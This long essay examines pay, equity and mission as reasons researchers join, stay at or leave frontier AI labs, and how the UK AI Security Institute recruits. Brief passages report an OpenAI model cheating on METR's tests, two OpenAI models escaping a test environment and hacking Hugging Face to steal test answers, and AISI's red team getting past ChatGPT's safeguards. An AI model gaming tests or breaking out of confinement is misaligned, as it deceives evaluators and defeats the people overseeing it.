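The nonprofit's biggest problem was the cost of computers. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that researchers could now combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, and that a competitive lab needed a cluster 10 to 100 times bigger than before. A month later he estimated that OpenAI could build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most valuable work, with less than $10 billion of hardware. For the following year he requested at most $12 million for equipment and $5 million to $6 million for running costs.

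OpenAI (2024), in a post attacking Musk's lawsuit, says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars. The emails broadly support this, although they show that the founders expected to need billions later, not immediately. According to the tax filings, OpenAI's non-salary spending rose from $4.6 million in 2016 to $14 million in 2017 and $38 million in 2018.

Donations fell short of the $1 billion in funding the founders had announced at Musk's urging. Fortune (2024) reported that, by OpenAI's account, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. In January 2018, Brockman reported that wealthy people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

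OpenAI's donations could pay a small team well, but not the hundreds of people it planned to hire. Brockman wanted 300 staff by the end of 2019 and 900 a year later. At the average pay of 2017, salaries would have been about $80 million a year for 300 people and about $240 million for 900, not counting the cost of computers. OpenAI received $34 million in donations in 2019.

The founders began negotiating over a for-profit company in the summer of 2017. Musk wanted a majority stake and initial control. Their version would have given him 51% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11% each, and according to Field it proposed a stake for each early employee by name. In September Brockman and Sutskever refused Musk's terms because they feared he could end up with sole control of the technology. They also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" influence their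 decisions. That admission deserves more weight than most of what either side has said since, because it was private and embarrassing.

When the talks failed, the founders told most of the staff that the for-profit plan was off. Many employees had followed the negotiations as they happened. Those who stayed at the nonprofit knew that its leaders had considered giving them shares and might do so again, so some may have accepted lower pay in the hope of equity later.

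In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control and moved most of its staff there. Investors and employees could receive returns up to a fixed limit, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. The first investors' limit was 100 times what they put in. Employees received units that worked much like shares, with their own limits. They also signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came before their financial interests.

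In his draft of the announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI needed to raise billions to attract and retain talented people, as well as for cloud computing and supercomputers. He wrote that the new structure would let OpenAI "attract employees with startup-like equity", nearly the same phrase he had used to Musk in 2015. The company had about 100 employees at the time, fewer than Sutskever had planned for that January.

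Salaries did not jump when OpenAI introduced the units. Schulman earned about $467,000 from the nonprofit and the company together in 2019, 14% less than the year before, possibly because he accepted less cash in return for units. One person's pay is weak evidence, but it suggests that OpenAI was changing the form of its pay as well as the amount.

### What the trial did and did not settle

Musk's lawsuit reached a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing the charity" to enrich themselves. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm and sued only after OpenAI became a strong competitor to his own AI company, xAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

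Musk's and OpenAI's accounts of the company's history affect how one interprets the early recruits' decisions to join. Musk's case depends on the claim that the founders promised a charity and then betrayed it for money, while OpenAI's depends on the claim that the change of structure served the mission all along. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted this finding and dismissed his claims. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether the founders had broken a charitable promise, and Musk said he would appeal.

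At the trial, Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer asked him about a line in his 2017 journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). Sutskever put his own stake at about $7 billion.

These fortunes are almost no evidence of why either man joined in 2015. OpenAI then had no shares to offer, and Brockman told the court that even in 2018 there was no sign it would ever be a financial success. His journal entry is better evidence because he wrote it at the time. It shows that by 2017 he was thinking about becoming very rich, though he could have joined for the mission and still believed in it.

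### The staff letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman. Within days, 738 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down and brought him back. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them all. The board then agreed to reinstate Altman, and he returned.

The staff may have been protecting their money. OpenAI was preparing to let employees sell units at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Someone with units worth $2 million had a strong financial reason to sign, whatever they thought of Altman.

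But employees with nearly any other motive would also have signed the letter. It accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission, and many employees may have believed that. Others may have been loyal to Altman, afraid their team would break up, or unwilling to be among the few missing from a list that all their colleagues could see. Microsoft's offer also made the threat to leave less risky, because anyone who carried it out could expect a well-paid job with the same people.

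Comparing how often employees with valuable units and new arrivals with none signed would reveal little about motives, because 96% of the staff signed and the two groups can hardly have differed much. Resignations in which people gave up their equity, such as some of the later ones over safety, are better evidence. Most of the signatories had joined after 2019, when OpenAI already offered equity, so their behaviour doesn't show why the founding team joined.

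### How much did the mission do?

The simplest explanation is that the mission attracted the founding team. Zaremba chose OpenAI over an offer several times larger, and Sutskever and others said they had done the same. The team turned down DeepMind's counter-offers when OpenAI had no products, no shares and no record of success. Musk's money made the lab possible, but a researcher who cared only about income could have earned more elsewhere.

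The other reading is that the mission attracted researchers because OpenAI combined it with most of what a good researcher would want anyway. Recruits could work with some of the best people in the field, publish, and choose ambitious problems, on salaries that most scientists would consider very high. They may also have enjoyed challenging Google. Anyone who expected the lab to succeed could hope that joining early would help their career.

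OpenAI's founders never relied on the mission alone for long. They raised salaries the day after the launch, paid Sutskever and Goodfellow star salaries, and abandoned the flat pay scale within two years. When they wanted hundreds of staff instead of dozens, they offered equity. The mission probably swayed a few people who had much better offers, and they then helped attract the rest. We cannot tell how large a pay cut the mission was worth to them, because no one was choosing between OpenAI and an equally exciting lab that lacked its mission.

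OpenAI also started with few people. Musk's welcome email on launch day went to eight recruits and founders, when Altman was hoping to attract many of the top 50 people in the field. A lab hiring so few exceptional people can look for those who care most about its purpose. By the time OpenAI began offering equity, it had about 100 staff and was already losing candidates over pay.

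## Why do safety-minded researchers leave AI laboratories, and why do others stay?

Once OpenAI began paying staff partly in equity, anyone who quit on principle could lose a lot of money. In 2024 several researchers left the company, some of whom said it neglected the dangers of powerful AI, and in 2026 others left Anthropic and OpenAI with similar warnings. These resignations are better evidence of what people will give up than most of the job offers of 2015, because by 2024 the shares had buyers. But many of those who left moved to another AI company, which is a much smaller sacrifice than taking a public-sector salary.

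### Where leavers go

A hypothetical researcher who earns $400,000 a year in salary and $600,000 in shares could lose none of that pay or all of it by leaving over safety, depending on what they do next.

| Destination | Someone who went there | New yearly pay (invented) | Pay gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival company | Jan Leike, OpenAI to Anthropic | $1 million | 0% |
| New company | Anthropic's founders | $200,000 plus founders' shares | 80% before counting the shares |
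| Nonprofit | Beth Barnes, OpenAI to METR | $400,000 | 60% |
| Government | Geoffrey Irving, Google DeepMind to AISI | $200,000 | 80% |
| No job | Daniel Kokotajlo, on leaving OpenAI | Nothing | 100% |

The pay described here is the invented researcher's, not that of the people named. Researchers who leave also forfeit their unvested shares, though a rival company can make up for the loss with a bigger share grant.

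For Anthropic's founders, leaving OpenAI was more a financial risk than a pay cut. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Amodei has said the group believed that models would keep getting more capable as they grew, but that growth alone would not make them safe. The founders gave up jobs at an established laboratory for shares in a company with no product. Those shares have since made them extremely rich, but they could not have counted on that in 2021.

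Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 because she wanted independence, and founded METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), she had realised at OpenAI that the field needed a research group outside the companies that could judge AI freely. METR takes no money from frontier laboratories or their employees. It now advertises salaries of up to $503,000, and its president, Chris Painter, says its pay is close to the companies' but doesn't include shares. Even if a nonprofit matched the average salary at OpenAI's British subsidiary, the lack of equity would leave a pay gap of about 66%.

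### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned. The team worked on ways to control AI far more capable than people. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI*, reprinted Leike's statement explaining his decision. Leike wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be "the best place in the world to do this research". But he had long disagreed with its leaders about priorities, his team had struggled to get computing power, and safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month to do similar work.

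In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on the long-term safety of AI and about 16 were left. Nearly half had left within months. He did not think anyone had organised the departures and described "people sort of individually giving up".

This count comes from one former employee, Kokotajlo, who said he could not speak to everyone's reasons. Some safety researchers did not choose to leave. Of the seven whom thezvi lists as leaving in the six months to May, OpenAI had fired two, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. People were also leaving other parts of the company, in at least one case to work with a friend at a robotics firm. Without knowing how many of OpenAI's other employees left in the same months, we can't say how much of the 47% was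 about safety. Because OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team after Leike's exit, a few of the later leavers may have lost their project, as the engineers at NASA's Marshall center did.

Still, Kokotajlo and Leike made overlapping complaints. Kokotajlo thought OpenAI was fairly close to building AI that could do most human work but was not ready for it. He told Goldman that publishing research on the risks had become harder, that communications and lobbying staff had more say over what researchers could publish, and that the company was sidelining the people who cared most about safety. He said the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 "sort of sealed the deal". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing the safest and most capable systems.

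At least five of the ten well-known leavers Goldman names stayed in the AI industry. Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces a list of AI company employees who signed an open letter in July 2026. It lists Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov at Anthropic, and John Schulman as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI start-up. The list covers only company staff, so it doesn't show how many of the other five went to nonprofits or government.

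### Kokotajlo's equity

OpenAI's exit terms in early 2024 made leaving unusually expensive. The company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement and forbade them from ever criticising it or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested, which could be worth millions of dollars.

Kokotajlo refused, giving up equity that thezvi reports made up 85% of his family's net worth.

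Resigning and refusing to sign were separate decisions. Resigning cost him his future pay and any unvested equity. Refusing to sign put at risk what he had already earned, but left him free to criticise OpenAI. The 85% therefore measures how much he would give up to speak freely, not the pay cut he would accept to work somewhere else.

Kokotajlo probably kept his equity in the end. Journalists revealed OpenAI's exit terms in May 2024, and Altman promised to fix them. Later that month the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Under the new terms, Kokotajlo lost only what he would have earned by staying, which matters for what he could afford to do afterwards. But when he made his choice he had good reason to expect to lose the equity too,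 so his motives should be judged by that larger loss.

The same terms make it hard to know why others left. William Saunders, who resigned from the superalignment team in February 2024, answered "no comment" when asked why. In his farewell message, Sutskever praised OpenAI's leaders and predicted that they would build safe and beneficial AI. He may well have meant it, but someone who had promised not to criticise the company could hardly have written anything harsher. In June 2024, according to The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, asked AI companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism over risks.

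### The public resignations of 2026

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within one week in February. The most widely read resignation came in September, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. According to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, his posts received 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's announcement.

Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. His job was to make models more capable, and he did not work on safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes his view that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked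 in a race to get there first".

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he left. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, adds that it would have vested two months later. Many technology companies make new employees wait a year for their first shares and then release a quarter of a four-year grant at once. Under that rule, someone with a $4 million grant who leaves after ten months gets no shares, but would have received $1 million in shares by staying two more months.

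A person who only wanted a different job would probably have waited. Coxon may have thought two more months of his work would do harm, or wanted to speak before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Savings from his time at OpenAI could also have made the loss easier to bear.

In October David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned with an essay in The Atlantic. He wrote that his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company was rushing from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening the security of its testing systems and working more with outside testers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer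 quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

A researcher's reason for leaving largely determines who could hire them next. Leike thought OpenAI gave safety research too few resources, and a rival company could offer more. A company could also address Robinson's complaint by adopting the precautions Robinson wanted. But Coxon objected to the race itself, and he had already tried the company with the strongest reputation for safety. An employer that does not build frontier models has a much better chance of hiring someone like him.

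### Who can afford to leave

Suppose one researcher has been at a laboratory for six years, has sold $6 million of shares and has $500,000 unvested. A colleague who joined last year has sold no shares and has $4 million unvested. If both resign, the first loses $500,000 but keeps the $6 million, while the second loses $4 million and has only savings from salary to live on.

At a 3% annual return, the first researcher's $6 million earns $180,000 a year. By the earlier calculation, if this person could earn $1 million elsewhere and would give up at most half of their total income, this investment income raises the largest pay cut they would accept from 50% to 59%. They could also spend the capital itself, so the true figure may be higher.

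Most people who leave for low-paid work are therefore likely to resemble the first researcher. Coxon resembled the second, as did Kokotajlo when he refused to sign. Their decisions are unusually good evidence of strong motives, but we can infer little from them about how many colleagues would do the same.

Anthropic's stock market listing should soon give many more people the money to leave. Its shares were due to start trading on 19 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). If insiders face the usual 180-day lock-up, they can begin to sell in mid-May 2027. Until then, an employee considering a public job has a strong reason to wait, at least if some of their shares have yet to vest.

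### The case for staying

People who stay argue first that safety research needs the most capable models and large amounts of computing power, and that the companies have both. A researcher who wants to know how a model learned to deceive its users may have to examine it during training, or retrain it differently. Leike's account supports this argument even though he resigned, since he joined OpenAI for the access and left partly because of a shortage of computing power. This research has also had practical uses. Goldman notes that people worried about future AI devised some of the most effective methods for controlling today's models.

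Outsiders can do part of this work. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, found that the model cheated repeatedly on difficult tasks, and sent OpenAI a report. But METR could run the tests only because OpenAI gave it access. Employees are not guaranteed access either, as Leike found, but they usually learn of a company's plans much sooner.

The other argument is that if the most worried people resign, the company will build the same model without their influence. Anthropic applies this reasoning to itself. According to Coxon, its theory is that no rival will behave as responsibly, so the world's best chance is for Anthropic to build extremely powerful AI first.

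Two of his senior colleagues publicly confirmed much of what he had written and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superhuman AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Nolan reports both replies. People who believe this and stay presumably think leaving would make things worse.

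Kokotajlo accepts some of the argument. He does not regret having joined OpenAI, thinks he probably did some good there and has friends who stayed to work on safety. But he told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable opinion inside a company depends on what most colleagues think and on their incentives. He was not surprised that each company decided it would be "good for humanity for them to win the race". Coxon told Mills that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

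Researchers who leave and those who stay disagree mainly about whether a worried employee changes any decision the company would otherwise have made. Leike's experience at OpenAI is discouraging because he had trouble getting enough computing power even though he was an executive and the company had publicly promised his team's field of research a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023. At Anthropic, if the most senior people are the most worried, a researcher does not need to convince them of the danger, but competition still pushes the company on, and nobody inside the company controls that competition.

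A safety researcher's influence also depends on who else stays. A person with inside knowledge of OpenAI told Vox that safety-minded employees' trust in Altman had collapsed "like dominoes falling one by one". When 14 of 30 people leave, the other 16 are less likely to win an argument, but they also have more reason to stay because nobody else will do the work.

The case for staying is also convenient, since it lets people keep some of the highest salaries in the world. That doesn't make it wrong, but it means we can infer little about people's motives from their staying alone. We would have better evidence if researchers could choose between these laboratories and a public one with the same models and pay, because they could then decide on the merits of the work, but no such public laboratory exists.

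### Refusing Meta's money

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered researchers at other laboratories more than they already earned. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) describes reported signing bonuses of over $100 million and packages of more than $300 million over four years. Several OpenAI employees accepted Meta's offers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told colleagues it felt as if someone had "broken into our home and stolen something". Altman told staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries".

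Amodei said that summer that many people at Anthropic had turned Meta down, some without agreeing to speak to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He also declined to match individual offers, saying it would be unfair to everyone else.

On paper, these refusals involved pay gaps as large as any public institute's. A $300 million package over four years is $75 million a year, so a researcher who stayed at a rival for $5 million a year gave up 93% of that. But they still earned $5 million, so we can't tell from this choice, or from Sutskever's in 2016, whether the person would live on £150,000.

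The refusals may not have been financial sacrifices. By Wilson's figures, Anthropic's valuation rose more than fifteenfold in about a year from May 2025. Ignoring dilution, an employee who began that year with $6.5 million of shares ended it with about $100 million, as much as one of Meta's famous bonuses. Nobody could be sure of this rise in 2025, but employees who see a laboratory's unreleased models are more likely than most people to expect its value to soar, and any who did would have had a selfish reason to stay.

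A refusal can also be temporary. In 2016, the engineer Andrew Tulloch's worries about a pay cut led Musk to improve OpenAI's offer. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Tulloch had rejected a Meta package worth as much as $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta disputed the description. Tulloch, who was then a co-founder of Thinking Machines and presumably had a large stake in it, moved to Meta in October.

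Retention figures are also hard to interpret. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI fits the idea that its mission keeps people, but its lead over DeepMind, which belongs to Google, is too small to be much evidence for it. Anthropic's staff also had rapidly growing equity, and most would have forfeited some of it by leaving. A good retention rate may not last, since Fortune (2026) described a stream of well-known researchers leaving DeepMind for OpenAI, Anthropic and their own start-ups.

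Companies do recruit on their missions, and this seems to work for some staff. OpenAI runs a six-month residency for people from fields such as physics and neuroscience, and looks for candidates who are passionate about AI. It pays them at a rate of $210,000 a year, far below what an experienced AI researcher earns. Lazarus reports that every resident offered a full-time job had accepted. This is weaker evidence of the mission's appeal than it seems, because a physicist has fewer well-paid alternatives than a machine learning specialist, and an offer from OpenAI is usually a large raise.

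### Protest without resignation

Employees who object to their company's conduct can leave, or they can stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice, and pointed out that easy exit can weaken voice because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies spoke up instead of leaving. Two of OpenAI's models had just escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The employees wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to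 "deliberately pace" frontier AI.

The signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some wanted to go further than the text they had signed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, accused the signatories of "softpedaling".

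Most signatories risked little by signing the letter. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24%) stayed anonymous. Hubinger and Marks took a bigger risk in September when they backed a colleague who had just accused their employer of gambling with people's lives.

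The signatures also give a rough idea of where worried employees work. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count that sets them against staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic employees signed the letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI employees. This could mean that safety-minded people prefer to work at Anthropic, though its staff may also have found it easier to sign a letter their chief executive had signed. The letter's organizers seem to have sought signatures mainly from senior employees, so the low overall rate does not measure how many employees agreed.

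Employees who speak out may still leave later. Coxon signed the letter in July and resigned six weeks afterwards. Other staff have protested over different issues while keeping their jobs. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that hundreds of employees urged their companies to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight.

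### Do companies and public bodies want the same people?

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, attacked Anthropic's appeal to idealists on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares were due to begin trading. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that improves itself. It also accused the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying in its own interest. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

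The signatories agree on little else. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as well as people who expect AI to destroy humanity and Guillaume Verdon, who wants to build it as fast as possible. A few, such as a co-founder of the rival laboratory xAI, have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving's signature is harder to dismiss because he had earlier left a frontier laboratory for government.

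Anthropic's leaders do not deny the danger. According to paddo, Amodei responded to Coxon's resignation by saying he mostly agreed with it, but then set out a plan for the company to keep building. He also called for the whole industry to slow down. The company argues that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals would take its place. Its critics reply that every company in a race can make the same argument.

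Branding is very unlikely to have deceived people like Hubinger, who know how little anyone understands about controlling superhuman AI and say so in public. They have much the same facts as the signatories but draw a different conclusion about where to work. Branding is more likely to attract newcomers, who have to judge a company from outside, and Coxon may have been one of them.

If a company can offer a mission too, a public body has to beat it on the difference between the two missions. A person will take the public job only if

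outside pay − public pay < value of the public mission − value of the company's mission

where the values are what each mission is worth to that person in money. Suppose three researchers could each earn £1 million at Anthropic, and each values the mission of a public institute at £500,000 a year. The first thinks Anthropic's mission is nearly as good and values it at £400,000, so would give up only £100,000 to move. The second sees Anthropic as an ordinary employer and would give up £500,000. The third thinks Anthropic does harm and would need £400,000 a year just to put up with that, so would give up £900,000. If the institute pays £150,000, it gets only the third, although all three care equally about its work.

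Companies and public bodies therefore compete for people with the same motive, and the companies usually win. Leike and at least two of his former colleagues left OpenAI and ended up at Anthropic, which could give them both a purpose and a frontier laboratory's pay. A public employer's best prospects are people who have lost faith in the companies, those who want the freedom to judge them, and perhaps those who have already made their money. Its pool of candidates should grow when a company breaks a safety promise and shrink when one keeps such a promise to its own disadvantage. To attract someone like Leike, a public employer would also have to provide the computing power he could not get at OpenAI.

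## How does the UK AI Security Institute hire from frontier laboratories?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has hired former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on government pay. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it in November 2023. Its staff test leading models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Its top advertised salary is £145,000, so a researcher who could earn millions elsewhere faces a much wider pay gap than those that led engineers to leave NASA. AISI partly offsets this gap by adding an allowance to civil-service salaries, and it can hire without the usual open competition.

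### Salary and allowance

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a base salary set by civil-service pay bands, plus what it calls a technical talent allowance. Staff receive the allowance with their monthly pay and can spend it as they like. In October 2025, AISI advertised a research post whose highest-paid level offered £145,000, made up of a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 allowance.

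AISI's first job adverts offered up to £135,000, more than three times the roughly £39,000 that the average civil servant in London earned. The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*, published the week after the launch, describes a job leading the analysis of safeguards, with a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of between £50,290 and £80,290, which made up most of the pay at the top of the range.

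The top salary has risen by only 7% since then. It was still £145,000 in November 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for jobs in its cyber team. Base salaries had gone up over the previous year, but AISI had cut the allowances by exactly as much:

| Level | Advertised salary | Base, October 2025 | Base, November 2026 | Allowance, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
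| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £40,850 | £24,150–£34,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £48,540 | £36,460–£46,460 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £63,165 | £41,835–£51,835 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £76,475 | £48,525–£58,525 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £76,475 | £68,525 |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays 28.97% of base salary into staff pensions and nothing on the allowance. A recruit at the top level therefore gained a little from the change, as the yearly contribution rose from £19,923 to £22,155. If the full £145,000 counted, the contribution would be about £42,000, so an AISI salary is worth less than the same salary in a government job without an allowance.

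### How large is the pay gap?

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) converts £145,000 to about $195,000. For a researcher who could earn $1 million elsewhere, the pay gap is

(1,000,000 − 195,000) ÷ 1,000,000 = 80.5%

The pay gap is about 90% for someone who could earn $2 million. AISI's pension contribution would narrow the smaller gap to about 78% if the other employer contributed nothing. Senior leaders at AISI can earn more than £145,000, so these figures may overstate what the best-known recruits gave up.

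Junior staff can also face wide pay gaps. The lowest technical salary, £65,000 (about $87,000), is 71% below the $300,000 that Metz gave as the low end for inexperienced AI specialists, an American figure from 2018.

But some of AISI's staff came from intelligence agencies and universities, and they may not have taken a pay cut. An official earning the London average of £39,000 who joined at £65,000 would have received a 67% raise.

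The best-known claim about AISI's recruits is that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. The New York Times states this as fact, after visiting the institute and interviewing several of its leaders. If this is right, a number of people have accepted a pay gap of at least 90%, far wider than any in the labour-market studies. However, the article gives no count and does not identify the packages. It could be describing people who resigned from a $3 million job, people who rejected a written offer or people who could probably have got one. If "many" meant 20 people, about four-fifths of the technical staff would have given up less, or nothing. AISI could settle the question by surveying rival offers, as Stern did.

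AISI could afford to pay somewhat more. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and just over 100 technical staff. If 100 of them earned £145,000, their salaries would cost £14.5 million, or 22% of the budget. Doubling those salaries would take the share to 44% and still leave them 61% below a $1 million salary. Paying 100 people $1 million each would cost about £74 million, more than the whole budget. Civil-service norms therefore probably prevent a moderate raise, much as at NASA, while the budget rules out matching the companies' pay.

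### Hiring without open competition

Government departments normally have to fill jobs through fair and open competition. That can be too slow for sought-after AI researchers, who are used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). AISI asked the Commission, which regulates civil-service hiring, for help in 2024.

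Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the appointment is part of a government employment scheme. AISI's parent department argued for an exemption based on need, because the team had to start work quickly and the jobs required AI skills it could not find elsewhere in government.

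The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals". Each approval lets AISI hire a small number of people for a specified type of role, using a specified method. The method includes technical and behavioural interviews, so candidates still have to show that they can do the job. For technical roles, AISI requires a CV, a short written statement, one or two skills tests, and two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders.

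AISI also has to report regularly to the Commission, which checks that it keeps to the terms. The Commission was satisfied enough to expand the pilot, let the department make more exempt appointments and offer the same approach to other organisations. As a further safeguard, the Commission publishes every exemption it approves at Pay Band 2 and above. Those are senior posts, so the list probably leaves out most of AISI's researchers, and the public can't tell how many of them were hired through exemptions.

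The Civil Service Commission does not report how long AISI now takes to hire someone. Its account is favourable, but it was written by the regulator that designed the scheme and includes praise from AISI's chief technology officer. When AISI hires without open competition, people who already know its staff are more likely to hear about a job. This probably helps AISI recruit from frontier laboratories, where its staff have former colleagues, but it disadvantages good candidates who have no such connections.

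The exemption doesn't remove the need for security vetting. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but some roles need a clearance that usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence. The highest level usually requires ten. The research post advertised in October 2025 needed the clearance with the two-year requirement, so a researcher who had spent their whole career in San Francisco could not have taken it.

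### What AISI offers besides money

In its job adverts, AISI promises early access to frontier models, plenty of computing power, a direct line to the prime minister's office and freedom from "product pressure". Researchers who leave a company because it gives safety too few resources, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI, would care about most of these.

AISI had to build up its access to models. In May 2024 a parliamentary committee called it a "major concern" that the institute could not test developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. By April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public because of the model's hacking ability.

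Outside researchers still see less than a company's own staff, so a company may be the better place to do some research. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models, while AISI says its collaborations give it "privileged access" to how companies develop them. Both could be true if companies describe their methods but withhold the details.

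AISI has priority access to the UK's public AI computing programme, which is worth more than £1.5 billion. That figure covers national supercomputers that AISI shares with other users, but even a modest portion could be generous for a staff of its size. Safety researchers may get more computing power there than at a company where they compete with product teams for it.

The institute has no regulatory powers, so its influence depends on persuasion. Its "red team", which attacks models to find their weaknesses, got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and reported the results to OpenAI. The team's leader, Xander Davies, says companies try to fix such problems and report back. After leaving his post as the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that he had been "part of the government" and not just an adviser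 to it. He also said other governments paid more attention to outside research when the institute presented it than when nonprofits approached them directly.

Some of AISI's attractions are unrelated to its mission. It offers flexible working, at least 25 days of holiday, paid study time and money for conferences. Staff can publish, although AISI keeps a lot of its research private. The recruiter Ellie O'Shea told The Stack that a security clearance can also raise a person's later pay. People who take a pay cut to join may therefore recover part of it in a later job.

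### Who came, and why

The AI Security Institute (AISI) brought in leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and 23 new researchers within a few months, according to its *Third progress report*. Of these recruits, Irving explains his decision to join most fully, in *Why I joined AISI*. He had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist in April 2024.

Irving thought AI safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. He believed good solutions would come with enough time, and that governments could help companies coordinate to gain that time. Technical work close to policy was also badly short of senior researchers, so he expected to achieve more at AISI than on a company's safety team. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

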